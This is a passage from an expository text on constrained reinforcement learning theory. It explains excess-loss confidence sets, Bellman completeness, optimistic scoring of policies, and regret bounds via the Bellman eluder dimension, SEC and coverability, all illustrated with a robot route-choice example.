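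$$\big(g-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}\big)^2(s,a)+\mathrm{Var}_{s'}\big(f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big).$$

With $g=f_h$, the first term is the squared residual. The second term measures how much the candidate's own next-state value varies, and it does not go away with more data. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this term penalizes candidates whose next-state values vary a lot, even when they are correct.

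To see the effect in the robot's case, suppose the square is busy on half of all trips and crossing it causes a near-collision exactly when it is busy. For the policy that always crosses, the true expected costs are 1 at a busy square, 0 at an empty one and 0.5 at the start of the fast route.

| Candidate | Start | Busy | Empty | Loss per trip, first step | Loss per trip, second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
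| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Compressed values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The compressed values have half the total loss of the true values, and no other candidate has a lower loss. An agent that minimised the total loss would therefore underestimate the danger of a busy square and overestimate the danger of an empty one, even after a million trips.

A second, independent next state from the same state and action would remove the bias. *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such pairs to construct an unbiased estimate of the residual, but drawing them requires a simulator. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that a fixed dataset never contains them, and an agent acting in a very large environment has the same problem because it hardly ever sees a state twice.

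### Subtracting the best fit

The unwanted variance depends on $f_{h+1}$ but not on $g$. The agent can therefore estimate it by regression: it keeps the targets $r^i_h+f_{h+1}(s^i_{h+1},\pi)$ fixed and finds the function that predicts them best. The ideal predictor is the backup $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}$, and its expected loss is exactly the variance. The agent searches for it in a helper class $\mathcal{G}_h$ and subtracts the smallest loss it finds. The result is the excess loss

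$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(f_h,f_{h+1})-\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h}\mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(g,f_{h+1}).$$

For the robot, the true values now have zero excess loss at both steps. The compressed values have zero excess loss at the first step and 1/16 per trip at the second, so the true values correctly rank ahead of them.

With plenty of data, the excess loss per record approaches the mean squared residual of $f$ minus the smallest mean squared distance between a helper function and the backup. The subtraction is exact if the helper class contains the backup. *Bellman completeness* is the assumption that it always does:

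$$\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}\in\mathcal{G}_h\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{c,h}f_{h+1}\in\mathcal{G}_h\qquad\text{for every }f\in\mathcal{F},\ \pi\in\Pi\text{ and }h.$$

The simplest choice is $\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{F}$, in which case the backup of every candidate must itself be a candidate.

If completeness fails, the agent subtracts too much. Suppose a candidate assigns 0.2 to a state and action where its backup is 0.5, and the closest helper function also assigns 0.2. The residual is $-0.3$, but the excess loss is zero, so the agent cannot detect the error however much data it has. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) says it is unclear whether this leftover error is any better than the variance it replaces.

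The agent can avoid the need for completeness by averaging temporal-difference errors without squaring them, since the squaring causes the bias. Jin and colleagues analyse an older algorithm, OLIVE, that eliminates candidates using such averages and needs only realizability. OLIVE has to run each policy it tests for a fresh batch of episodes, and they report that it needs more data and has no guarantee of sublinear regret.

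### A confidence set for every policy

The excess loss of the true Q-function is not exactly zero in a finite sample, since some helper function may fit the observed targets slightly better by luck. The agent therefore keeps every candidate whose excess loss is at most a threshold $\beta$. For each policy, this gives the confidence set

$$\mathcal{F}^k_r(\pi)=\Big\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(f_h,f_{h+1})\le\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}_h}\mathcal{L}^{\pi}_{r,h}(g,f_{h+1})+\beta\ \text{ for all }h\Big\},$$

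and a second set $\mathcal{F}^k_c(\pi)$, which the agent builds from the observed costs in the same way. The threshold is of order

$$\beta\asymp H^2\log\frac{|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|KH}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. A separate helper class adds its own size to $|\mathcal{F}|$, and for infinite classes covering numbers replace the sizes.

This threshold is large enough to keep the true Q-function of every policy in its set. To see why, fix a policy, a step and a helper function $g$. Let $y_i$ be the target in episode $i$ when the next-state value is the true one. Write $d_i$ for the difference between $g$ and $Q^{\pi}_{r,h}$ at the state and action of episode $i$, and $\varepsilon_i=y_i-Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s^i_h,a^i_h)$ for the noise in the target. Expanding the squares shows that the loss of the true function exceeds that of $g$ by

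$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(2d_i\varepsilon_i-d_i^2\big).$$

By the Bellman equation, the noise has mean zero given the state and action. This holds even though the agent used earlier results to choose its policy, because the next state still follows $P_h$. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same fact to evaluate policies from replayed data.

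If $D$ is the sum of the $d_i^2$, the noise terms add up to roughly $H\sqrt{D}$ at most, while the other terms subtract $D$. A helper function farther from the truth has a larger $D$, which increases both the noise that could favor it and the amount subtracted. The difference $H\sqrt{D}-D$ never exceeds $H^2/4$, however many episodes there are.

A short calculation makes this precise. The targets lie between 0 and $H$, so Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for random quantities of limited range, gives

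$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac{2}{H^2}\big(2d_i\varepsilon_i-d_i^2\big)\Big)\,\Big|\,\text{the past},s^i_h,a^i_h\Big]\le 1.$$

Multiplying over episodes and applying Markov's inequality, we find that the sum exceeds $\beta$ with probability at most $e^{-2\beta/H^2}$. The agent needs this for two signals, $K$ episodes, $H$ steps, $|\Pi|$ policies and (with $\mathcal{G}=\mathcal{F}$) at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ helper functions. Adding up the failure probabilities shows that

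$$\beta=\frac{H^2}{2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|KH}{\delta}$$

is enough for all of them to hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. Jin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their algorithm with Freedman's inequality, which also uses the fact that the noise shrinks along with $d_i$.

Every quantity in the threshold is known before the first episode. In the robot example, with two steps, 10,000 trips, a million candidates, 1,000 policies and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 69, and the compressed values drop out of the set after about 1,100 crossings. With a million policies instead of 1,000, $\beta$ would rise only to about 82.

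The proof that the truth stays in its set never used completeness. It needed only $Q^{\pi}_r$ and $Q^{\pi}_c$ to belong to $\mathcal{F}$. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws this distinction: realizability makes the resulting bounds valid, and completeness makes them tight. Under completeness, the backup of a candidate is one of the helper functions, so a candidate in the set has a loss at most $\beta$ above that of its own backup. This difference is on average the squared residual, and a similar concentration argument gives

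$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(f_h-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}\big)^2(s^i_h,a^i_h)\le C\beta$$

for a constant $C$. Every remaining candidate therefore has small residuals on the past data, which is what makes it possible to bound the sum of estimation errors over all episodes.

### Two estimates and one score

From the two sets the agent computes the highest reward and the lowest cost that the data still allow:

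$$\overline{V}^k_r(\pi)=\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}^k_r(\pi)}f_1(s_1,\pi),\qquad \underline{V}^k_c(\pi)=\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}^k_c(\pi)}f_1(s_1,\pi).$$

The score of a policy at price $\lambda$ is its optimistic Lagrangian,

$$\widehat{L}^k(\pi,\lambda)=\overline{V}^k_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(\underline{V}^k_c(\pi)-b\big).$$

If the true functions are in their sets, then $\overline{V}^k_r(\pi)\ge V^{\pi}_r$ and $\underline{V}^k_c(\pi)\le V^{\pi}_c$. Since $\lambda$ is not negative, subtracting $\lambda$ times a smaller cost leaves a larger number, so

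$$\widehat{L}^k(\pi,\lambda)\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_r-\lambda\,(V^{\pi}_c-b)\;=\;L(\pi,\lambda).$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this inequality holds simultaneously for every policy, episode and Lagrange multiplier. It also holds for mixture policies, because averaging both sides over $\Pi$ preserves it.

The agent may even choose the multiplier $\lambda$ after looking at the data, because $\lambda$ does not enter either confidence set. An agent that evaluated the combined signal $r-\lambda c$ would need a separate guarantee for each multiplier it might use. Zhan and colleagues face this difficulty in games against an adaptive opponent, where the opponent's policy enters the backup and the logarithm of the number of opposing policies appears in their threshold. They note that the game they use to represent a CMDP has a special structure that avoids this difficulty.

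The confidence sets also supply the measure of uncertainty that a general class lacked, which is the spread of the values that remain in the set. For problems without constraints, *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) instead fits one function by least squares, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for uncertainty at every step. With confidence sets, the agent is optimistic only about the starting state, and the function it picks must still be roughly consistent from one step to the next. However, the agent has to search the whole set, which Jin and colleagues concede cannot be done efficiently in general.

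### Why assume the lowest cost?

The agent scores a policy by the lowest cost that the data allow, because an agent that assumed the highest cost might never learn the true cost. Before the robot first crosses the square, the data are compatible with a near-collision on every trip. A robot that assumed this and put a high weight on cost would stay on the slow route, collect no data about the square, and forever earn 0.2 less reward per trip than the best mixture.

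Under optimism, the robot tries the fast route because it might be safe. If it is, the robot has found a good policy. If not, the crossings produce data that raise the route's lowest plausible cost. The agent can stay wrong for long only about policies it does not play, and those errors do no harm. *Double Duality* (Li and Liu, 2024) uses the same principle for constrained problems with more general objectives, though its agent is optimistic about models of the environment rather than value functions.

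The robot risks near-collisions to gather this evidence. With the threshold of 69 and a class rich enough to contain all the relevant values, the lowest cost in the robot's set stays below the limit of 0.3 for about the first 5,000 crossings. The true cost is 0.5, so the robot has about 2,500 near-collisions while the fast route's score is still within the limit. The theoretical threshold is a worst-case figure, and a smaller one would shorten this period, but every optimistic agent goes through such a period. The method limits how long an agent can keep using a policy that exceeds the limit, but it doesn't prevent the agent from trying one.

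Liu and colleagues' algorithm plans with a relaxed budget $b+\tau$ when it is allowed to exceed the original budget slightly, and with a tightened budget $b-\Delta$ when it must satisfy the original constraint. Tightening leaves room for estimation errors but gives up some reward.

Optimism is no longer justified when the agent cannot collect new data, because no later episode could correct an overoptimistic score. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds a similar set for each policy from a fixed dataset and scores the policy by the lowest reward value in the set. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds such a set for costs and uses the highest value.

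### From the optimal policy to all policies

The confidence set is based on GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), the main algorithm of Jin and colleagues. GOLF solves problems without constraints and keeps a single set of candidates for $Q^*$, the Q-function of the optimal policy. Its loss uses the maximum $\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s',a')$ where the loss above uses $f_{h+1}(s',\pi)$. In each episode, GOLF picks the candidate with the highest value at the starting state and plays its greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest value under that candidate in every state.

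This does not carry over directly to a CMDP. The optimal policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$ depends on $\lambda$, so the estimation target would change from episode to episode. A greedy policy is also deterministic, while the solution of a CMDP may have to be randomized. Zhan and colleagues therefore evaluate every policy in $\Pi$ separately. $Q^{\pi}_r$ and $Q^{\pi}_c$ do not depend on $\lambda$, and once the agent has scored the policies, it can mix them in any proportions.

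More recently, *Eluder dimension* (Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues, 2026) replaces the squared loss in GOLF with others, such as the log-loss, to get regret bounds that shrink when the best achievable cost is small. It cites a result that the squared loss cannot give such bounds.

Evaluating every policy requires a stronger form of completeness. GOLF needs only one backup for each candidate, under that candidate's greedy policy. Here the helper class must contain the backup of every candidate under every policy in $\Pi$. The main difficulty is that the designer must choose this class without knowing the transition probabilities that determine the backups. The number of backups is a smaller problem, because there are at most $|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|$ for each signal and step, and this number enters $\beta$ only through its logarithm.

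Pessimistic methods need weaker completeness assumptions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* requires completeness only for the policy it compares its result with, because a loose lower bound on any other policy does no harm. For an optimistic agent, a loose bound on any policy it plays is harmful, and those policies aren't known in advance.

Enlarging $\mathcal{F}$ does not necessarily help, because the class must also contain the backup of each added function. Consider a two-step problem in which the true cost is zero at the first step and proportional to the length of a queue at the second. The only feature at the first step is the expected length of that queue. If the length is the only feature at the second step, the linear class is complete. Adding the squared length as another second-step feature keeps the true function in the class, but the backup of the new feature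 is the expected squared length. This depends on the variance of the queue length as well as its mean, so a linear function of the mean cannot represent it in general.

Linear functions do satisfy completeness for every policy in a *linear MDP*, where the rewards, the costs and the transition probabilities are all linear in the same known features $\phi(s,a)$. If $r_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$ and $P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu_h(s')$, then

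$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1})(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_h+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\Big).$$

The policy and the candidate affect only the weights in the brackets, so the backup is always linear in $\phi$. It also stays within range if candidates at step $h$ never exceed $H-h+1$, the most the remaining steps can yield. The queue example shows that linear Q-functions are not enough, and that the transitions have to be linear too.

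Wang and colleagues assume that the backup of *every* function from states to $[0,H]$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$, which covers all policies at once. Tabular and linear MDPs satisfy this assumption. They suggest that it holds approximately for expressive classes such as deep neural networks, and extend their regret bound to the approximate case. However, a more expressive class has a larger covering number and therefore a larger threshold.

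A large $\Pi$ can also weaken the regret bound. Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, study algorithms that adjust the action probabilities in each state after every new value estimate. The range of policies such an algorithm can reach grows as it learns. In their analysis, the logarithm of the covering number can grow in proportion to the number of updates, which makes the regret bound vacuous. They avoid this by estimating $Q^*$ instead, as GOLF does, and by resetting the policy whenever they update the estimate. Zhan and colleagues keep $\log|\Pi|$ constant by fixing a finite $\Pi$ before learning starts, but the agent must then score every policy in $\Pi$ in every episode.

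## How do Bellman residuals bound the total estimation error?

An optimistic agent tends to overestimate the reward of the policy it plays and to underestimate the cost. In episode $k$ its two errors are

$$\overline{V}^k_r(\pi^k)-V^{\pi^k}_r\qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\pi^k}_c-\underline{V}^k_c(\pi^k).$$

Neither is negative as long as the true Q-functions are in their confidence sets. If the agent kept choosing policies that it misjudged, the total errors could grow in proportion to $K$, and the optimistic scores would be useless. To show that each total grows only like $\sqrt{K}$, we first write the error in a policy's value in terms of Bellman residuals, which the confidence sets limit.

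### The telescoping identity

Take any candidate $f$, with $f_{H+1}=0$, and any policy $\pi$. Then

$$f_1(s_1,\pi)-V^{\pi}_r=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\big(f_h-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}\big)(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

The left side is the error in the estimated value, and the right side is the sum of the expected residuals along the path that $\pi$ itself takes.

For the proof, let the agent follow $\pi$. The expectation of $f_h(s_h,a_h)$ is then the expectation of $f_h(s_h,\pi)$, because $\pi$ chooses the action. By the definition of the backup, the expectation of $(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1})(s_h,a_h)$ is the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expectation of $f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)$. The term for step $h$ is therefore

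$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_h(s_h,\pi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},\pi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_h(s_h,a_h)].$$

When we sum over $h$, every value except the one at $s_1$ cancels, leaving $f_1(s_1,\pi)$ minus the expected total reward. The proof doesn't require realizability or completeness, and it also works for costs if we replace $r_h$ with $c_h$.

The robot that always crosses the square gives a two-step check. Suppose a candidate underestimates its costs as follows.

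| | Start | Busy | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's cost value | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| One-step backup | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Residual | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Probability of a visit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step contributes −0.1 and the second contributes $0.5\times(-0.4)=-0.2$, for a total of −0.3. The candidate's estimate of the route's cost is 0.2 and the true cost is 0.5, so the estimation error is also −0.3.

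Residuals of opposite sign can cancel in this sum. The compressed values from the previous section, 0.75 for a busy square and 0.25 for an empty one, have residuals of −0.25 and 0.25. They average to zero, and the compressed value at the start is correct.

### Small residuals in the wrong place

Let $f^k$ be the function in $\mathcal{F}^k_r(\pi^k)$ with the highest starting value, and write $\delta^k_h=f^k_h-\mathcal{T}^{\pi^k}_{r,h}f^k_{h+1}$ for its residual. The identity turns the total reward error into

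$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\overline{V}^k_r(\pi^k)-V^{\pi^k}_r\big)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}\big[\delta^k_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The confidence set limits the same residual, but on the data of earlier policies. The concentration argument that bounds the squared residuals on the recorded steps also bounds their expectations:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}\big[\delta^k_h(s_h,a_h)^2\big]\le C\beta.$$

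A function can satisfy this bound and still be badly wrong in states that $\pi^k$ visits. If the robot has only taken the slow route, a candidate that assigns zero cost to the square fits every record perfectly. When the robot first crosses the square, the candidate's residual averages −0.5.

The agent could avoid the mismatch by collecting fresh data with each new policy. Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, run the current policy for a batch of episodes to evaluate it. Their policies change slowly, so one batch can serve several updates. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the method needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$, or $1/\varepsilon^4$ if it never reuses a batch. This is slower than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate that corresponds to regret growing like $\sqrt{K}$.

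To get the faster rate, the agent has to reuse old data and rely on large prediction errors being rare. Once the robot has crossed the square, the crossing is in its data, and a candidate that assigns the crossing zero cost begins to accumulate loss. The same kind of error can therefore recur only a limited number of times, so the total error depends on how many different kinds of error are possible.

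### The Bellman eluder dimension

Jin and colleagues count them with the Bellman eluder dimension, which extends the eluder dimension that Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for problems without states. The form needed here uses two sets for each step $h$. The first contains the residual functions $f_h-\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{r,h}f_{h+1}$ for all $f\in\mathcal{F}$ and $\pi\in\Pi$, and the second contains the distributions of $(s_h,a_h)$ that the policies in $\Pi$ produce.

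A distribution $\nu$ is *$\varepsilon$-independent* of $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n$ if some residual function $g$ satisfies

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[g]\big)^2}\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{but}\qquad\big|\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[g]\big|>\varepsilon.$$

In words, $g$ is small on all the earlier distributions and large on the new one. If no such $g$ exists, $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-dependent on them. The Bellman eluder dimension $d$ at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which, for a single $\varepsilon'\ge\varepsilon$, every distribution is $\varepsilon'$-independent of those before it, maximized over steps $h$.

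This resembles the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest list of vectors in which none is a linear combination of its predecessors. The agent needs only $\beta$ to build its confidence sets. It never has to compute $d$, which we use only to analyse its performance.

### Counting the surprises

Fix a step $h$. Let $\mu_k$ be the distribution of $(s_h,a_h)$ under $\pi^k$, and let $e_k=|\mathbb{E}_{\mu_k}[\delta^k_h]|$ be the size of the surprise in episode $k$. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the confidence set guarantees

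$$\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[\delta^k_h]\big)^2\le B,\qquad B=C\beta.$$

Jin and colleagues adapt an argument of Russo and Van Roy to show that at most $(B/\varepsilon^2+1)\,d$ episodes can have a surprise larger than $\varepsilon$.

We go through the episodes with $e_k>\varepsilon$ in order and sort their distributions into $L$ bins, where $L$ is the smallest integer greater than $B/\varepsilon^2$. We put each distribution into a bin whose contents it is $\varepsilon$-independent of, if there is one. Each bin's contents form an independent sequence, so no bin can hold more than $d$ distributions. If there were more than $Ld$ such episodes, at least one of their distributions would therefore be $\varepsilon$-dependent on the contents of every bin.

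The distribution of that episode would be $\varepsilon$-dependent on the contents of every bin. Since its residual exceeds $\varepsilon$ on average, dependence means that the squared averages of this residual under the distributions in each bin add up to more than $\varepsilon^2$. The total over all $L$ bins would then exceed $L\varepsilon^2$, which is greater than $B$. The confidence set rules this out, so there are at most $Ld$ large surprises, and $L$ is at most $B/\varepsilon^2+1$.

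It remains to turn the count into a sum. Arrange the surprises from largest to smallest. If the $t$-th largest exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $t\le(B/\varepsilon^2+1)d$, which rearranges to $\varepsilon\le\sqrt{dB/(t-d)}$ for $t>d$. The $t$-th largest surprise is therefore at most $\sqrt{dB/(t-d)}$, unless it is already below the smallest scale we consider, $1/\sqrt{K}$. The first $d$ surprises are at most $H$ each, since the candidates and their backups lie between 0 and $H$. Altogether

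$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}e_k\;\le\;\sqrt{K}+dH+\sum_{t=d+1}^{K}\sqrt{\frac{dB}{t-d}}\;\le\;\sqrt{K}+dH+2\sqrt{dBK}.$$

The last term dominates once $K$ is larger than $d$, up to constants. Adding up the $H$ steps gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\overline{V}^k_r(\pi^k)-V^{\pi^k}_r\big)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{d\beta K}.$$

The threshold $\beta$ itself contains a factor $H^2$, so in terms of the original quantities the total is of order $H^2\sqrt{dK\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|KH/\delta)}$.

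The same steps apply to cost. Take the function in $\mathcal{F}^k_c(\pi^k)$ with the lowest starting value and use the backup $\mathcal{T}^{\pi}_{c,h}$. The residuals now tend to be negative, which changes nothing because the argument uses absolute values:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi^k}_c-\underline{V}^k_c(\pi^k)\big)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{d\beta K}.$$

The dimensions for reward and cost can differ because their residual functions differ. From here on, $d$ denotes the larger. Neither bound contains $\lambda$. The argument holds however the agent picks $\pi^k$ from $\Pi$, even at random.

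The identity explains how long the robot's fast route keeps its acceptable score. With $\beta=69$, after $n$ crossings the surviving candidate with the lowest cost can have a residual of about $-\sqrt{69/n}$ at the start and $-\sqrt{138/n}$ at a busy square. Since the robot meets a busy square on half of its trips, the two residuals together underestimate the cost by about $14.2/\sqrt{n}$, or by the full 0.5 while $n$ is small. Over the first 5,000 crossings, the underestimates add up to about 1,600. The trips exceed the limit by 1,000 in total. This excess cannot be larger than the sum of the underestimates, because the estimated cost always stays within the limit.

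### The linear case

In a linear MDP, the counting argument becomes a matrix calculation. Let $m$ be the number of features, since $d$ denotes the Bellman eluder dimension. Every candidate and backup is linear in $\phi$, so the residual has the form $\delta^k_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top w_k$ for some weight vector $w_k$. Its expectation under $\pi^k$ is $x_k^\top w_k$, where $x_k=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\phi(s_h,a_h)]$ is the average feature vector under this policy. Assume that $x_k$ has length at most 1 and $w_k$ has length at most $W$.

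Collect the past directions in the matrix $M_k=I+\sum_{i<k}x_ix_i^\top$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$(x_k^\top w_k)^2\;\le\;u_k\,\big(w_k^\top M_kw_k\big),\qquad u_k=x_k^\top M_k^{-1}x_k.$$

The second factor equals $\|w_k\|^2+\sum_{i<k}(x_i^\top w_k)^2$, which the confidence set keeps below $W^2+B$. The number $u_k$ measures how new the direction $x_k$ is. It is close to 1 if $x_k$ is a unit vector in a direction that no earlier policy has explored, and close to 0 if many earlier policies have explored its direction.

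Each new direction enlarges the determinant of the matrix, since $\det M_{k+1}=(1+u_k)\det M_k$. But the determinant cannot become very large. The diagonal entries of $M_{K+1}$ add up to at most $m+K$, so its determinant is at most $(1+K/m)^m$. Taking logarithms, and using $u\le2\log(1+u)$ for $u$ between 0 and 1, we get

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_k\;\le\;2m\log\Big(1+\frac{K}{m}\Big).$$

This is the elliptical potential lemma. With 10 features and 10,000 episodes the sum is at most 138, so the average $u_k$ is below 0.014. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once more, this time to the sum over episodes, yields

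$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}|x_k^\top w_k|\;\le\;\sqrt{2m\log\Big(1+\frac{K}{m}\Big)\,(W^2+B)\,K}.$$

This is the general bound with $m\log K$ in place of $d$. Jin and colleagues also use determinants to bound the dimension directly. Each new member of an independent sequence multiplies the determinant of a similar matrix by at least 3/2, but the determinant can grow only like the $m$-th power of the sequence's length, so the sequence must end after about $m\log(1/\varepsilon)$ members. The logarithm of the covering number of a linear class is also about $m$, so without constraints the regret is proportional to $m\sqrt{K}$, which matched the best rate known at the time.

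### Greedy policies and given policies

Jin and colleagues define $d$ for the greedy policies of GOLF, where each candidate has a single residual function, $f_h-\mathcal{T}_hf_{h+1}$, and the backup $\mathcal{T}_h$ assumes the best action at the next step. In a CMDP, each candidate has one residual function for every policy in $\Pi$. Adding residual functions can lengthen the longest independent sequence but never shorten it, so the dimension may be large here even if it is small for greedy policies.

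The difference does not matter in the linear case, because the sum of the $u_k$ depends on the directions $x_k$ and not on the number of weight vectors. The sum stays below $2m\log(1+K/m)$ however large $\Pi$ is.

Completeness gives another way to limit $d$. If the helper class is $\mathcal{F}$ itself, every residual is the difference of two members of $\mathcal{F}$. We can then apply the counting argument to the recorded state-action pairs instead of to distributions. The original eluder dimension of $\mathcal{F}$ measures how often two members can agree on past points and disagree on a new one, so it bounds how often a residual can be small on past points and large on a new one. Replacing expectations with values at the recorded points adds only a random error of order $H\sqrt{K}$ per step, up to logarithmic factors.

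### Where the dimension is small, and where it is not

A table is a linear class with one feature per state and action, so its dimension is about $SA$. Jin and colleagues list several larger families for the greedy version. In a kernel MDP, each state and action can have infinitely many features, but if most of them matter little, a finite "effective dimension" replaces $m$. A generalised linear class applies a fixed increasing function, such as the logistic curve, to a weighted sum of features. Its dimension is also about $m$, up to a factor that depends on how steep the curve is. The definition also covers problems of low Bellman rank, where the expected residual is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for the candidate.

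The dimension can be large even in environments that are easy to learn. Suppose the robot's camera also records the clouds, which affect neither its route nor its costs. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) call such environments exogenous block MDPs. They construct one with two steps and two actions in which the Bellman eluder dimension grows in proportion to the number of candidate functions. A bound that contains $d$ is then too loose to be useful when the class is rich, although GOLF learns the problem quickly and its regret depends on the number of candidate functions only through its logarithm.

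The cancellation seen in the compressed values causes the problem. A candidate can be too high under some cloud patterns and too low under others, so its average residual is zero for every policy tried so far. A new policy that reacts to the clouds can stop these errors from cancelling and reveal a large average error. Each such policy counts toward the dimension.

The confidence set would have excluded such a candidate, because it limits the average of the *squared* residuals, which cannot cancel. The counting argument lost this information when it replaced the average of the squares with the square of the average. A squared version of the dimension keeps the information by changing the condition on earlier distributions to $\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{\mu_i}[g^2]\le\varepsilon^2$. The same proof works, and the new dimension is never larger than the original. Tan and colleagues use this version.

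### Replacing the count by a sum

Xie and colleagues also identify a weakness in the squared version, which measures whether a surprise exceeds $\varepsilon$ but not by how much. In some problems the squared version grows like $1/\varepsilon$ and can then give a bound no better than order $K^{2/3}$, even though GOLF achieves $\sqrt{K}$.

Their remedy is the *sequential extrapolation coefficient* (SEC), which adds up the sizes of the surprises directly. With values between 0 and $H$, it is the largest possible value, over all steps and all sequences of residuals and policies, of

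$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\delta^k_h]\big)^2}{\max\big\{H^2,\ \sum_{i<k}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}[(\delta^k_h)^2]\big\}}.$$

Each term compares the current surprise with the evidence already collected against the same function. The confidence set keeps the denominator below $\max\{H^2,B\}$, so a single use of Cauchy–Schwarz replaces the whole argument with bins:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^k}[\delta^k_h]\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{SEC}\cdot\max\{H^2,B\}\cdot K}.$$

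The coefficient is at most of order $d\log K$, and Tan and colleagues point to problems where it stays constant while $d$ grows like $\sqrt{K}$.

Xie and colleagues also bound it by a quantity that doesn't involve the candidate functions at all. *Coverability* adds up, over all states and actions, the highest probability with which any policy in $\Pi$ can reach them:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\,q^{\pi}_h(s,a).$$

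The SEC is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log K$. At its second step, the robot can be on the slow route with probability 1, or at a busy or an empty square with probability 0.5 each. At either square, it can cross or turn back. If the slow route offers one action, summing these probabilities over all state-action pairs gives $1+4\times0.5=3$. Adding a thousand equally likely cloud patterns multiplies the number of states by a thousand but divides the probability of reaching each one by a thousand, so the sum is still 3.

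This bound suits a CMDP because it holds for any set of residual functions, so it applies whether the policies are greedy or given. Completeness is still needed, however. Xie and colleagues call their result for exogenous block MDPs a "luckiness" guarantee because nobody knows how to construct a complete class for every such problem.

Other measures change the learning method as well as the analysis. Bilinear classes, which Du and colleagues proposed in 2021, allow other losses in place of the Bellman residual, so they cover agents that learn a model of the environment. Jin and colleagues find that neither framework contains the other. For generalised linear classes, they put the Bellman eluder dimension at about $m$ and the corresponding quantity for bilinear classes at $m^2$ or more.

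The decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and colleagues introduced in the same year, is even more general. Xie and colleagues note that coverability also bounds this coefficient, but that the accompanying algorithm needs a class of models that contains the true environment. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of models rather than of the number of value functions. For a robot with a camera, a model has to predict the next image, whereas a value function only predicts a number.

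The Bellman eluder dimension is still used despite its gaps. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) adapts it to agents that prepare for worst-case transition dynamics. These agents must also learn their backups from data, which adds a second error term to the regret bound.

### Looking only near the truth

For logistic models, the factor that Jin and colleagues leave out of their estimate can be very large. If the weighted sum of features ranges from $-S$ to $S$, the logistic curve is nearly flat at the ends, so very different weights produce almost the same predictions there. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of the losses can grow exponentially in $S$. However, the constant in their lower bound is so small that the bound exceeds the number of features only when $S$ is above roughly 50,000. The theorem therefore rules out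 a general upper bound that doesn't grow exponentially in $S$, but it gives little information about the dimension at realistic values of $S$.

The growth matters most when the best achievable cost is small. In online advertising, where even good adverts rarely get a click, the relevant probability may be about $e^{-S}$. A regret bound proportional to the square root of this probability would be small, but a dimension of order $e^S$ under the same square root cancels the factor of $e^{-S}$.

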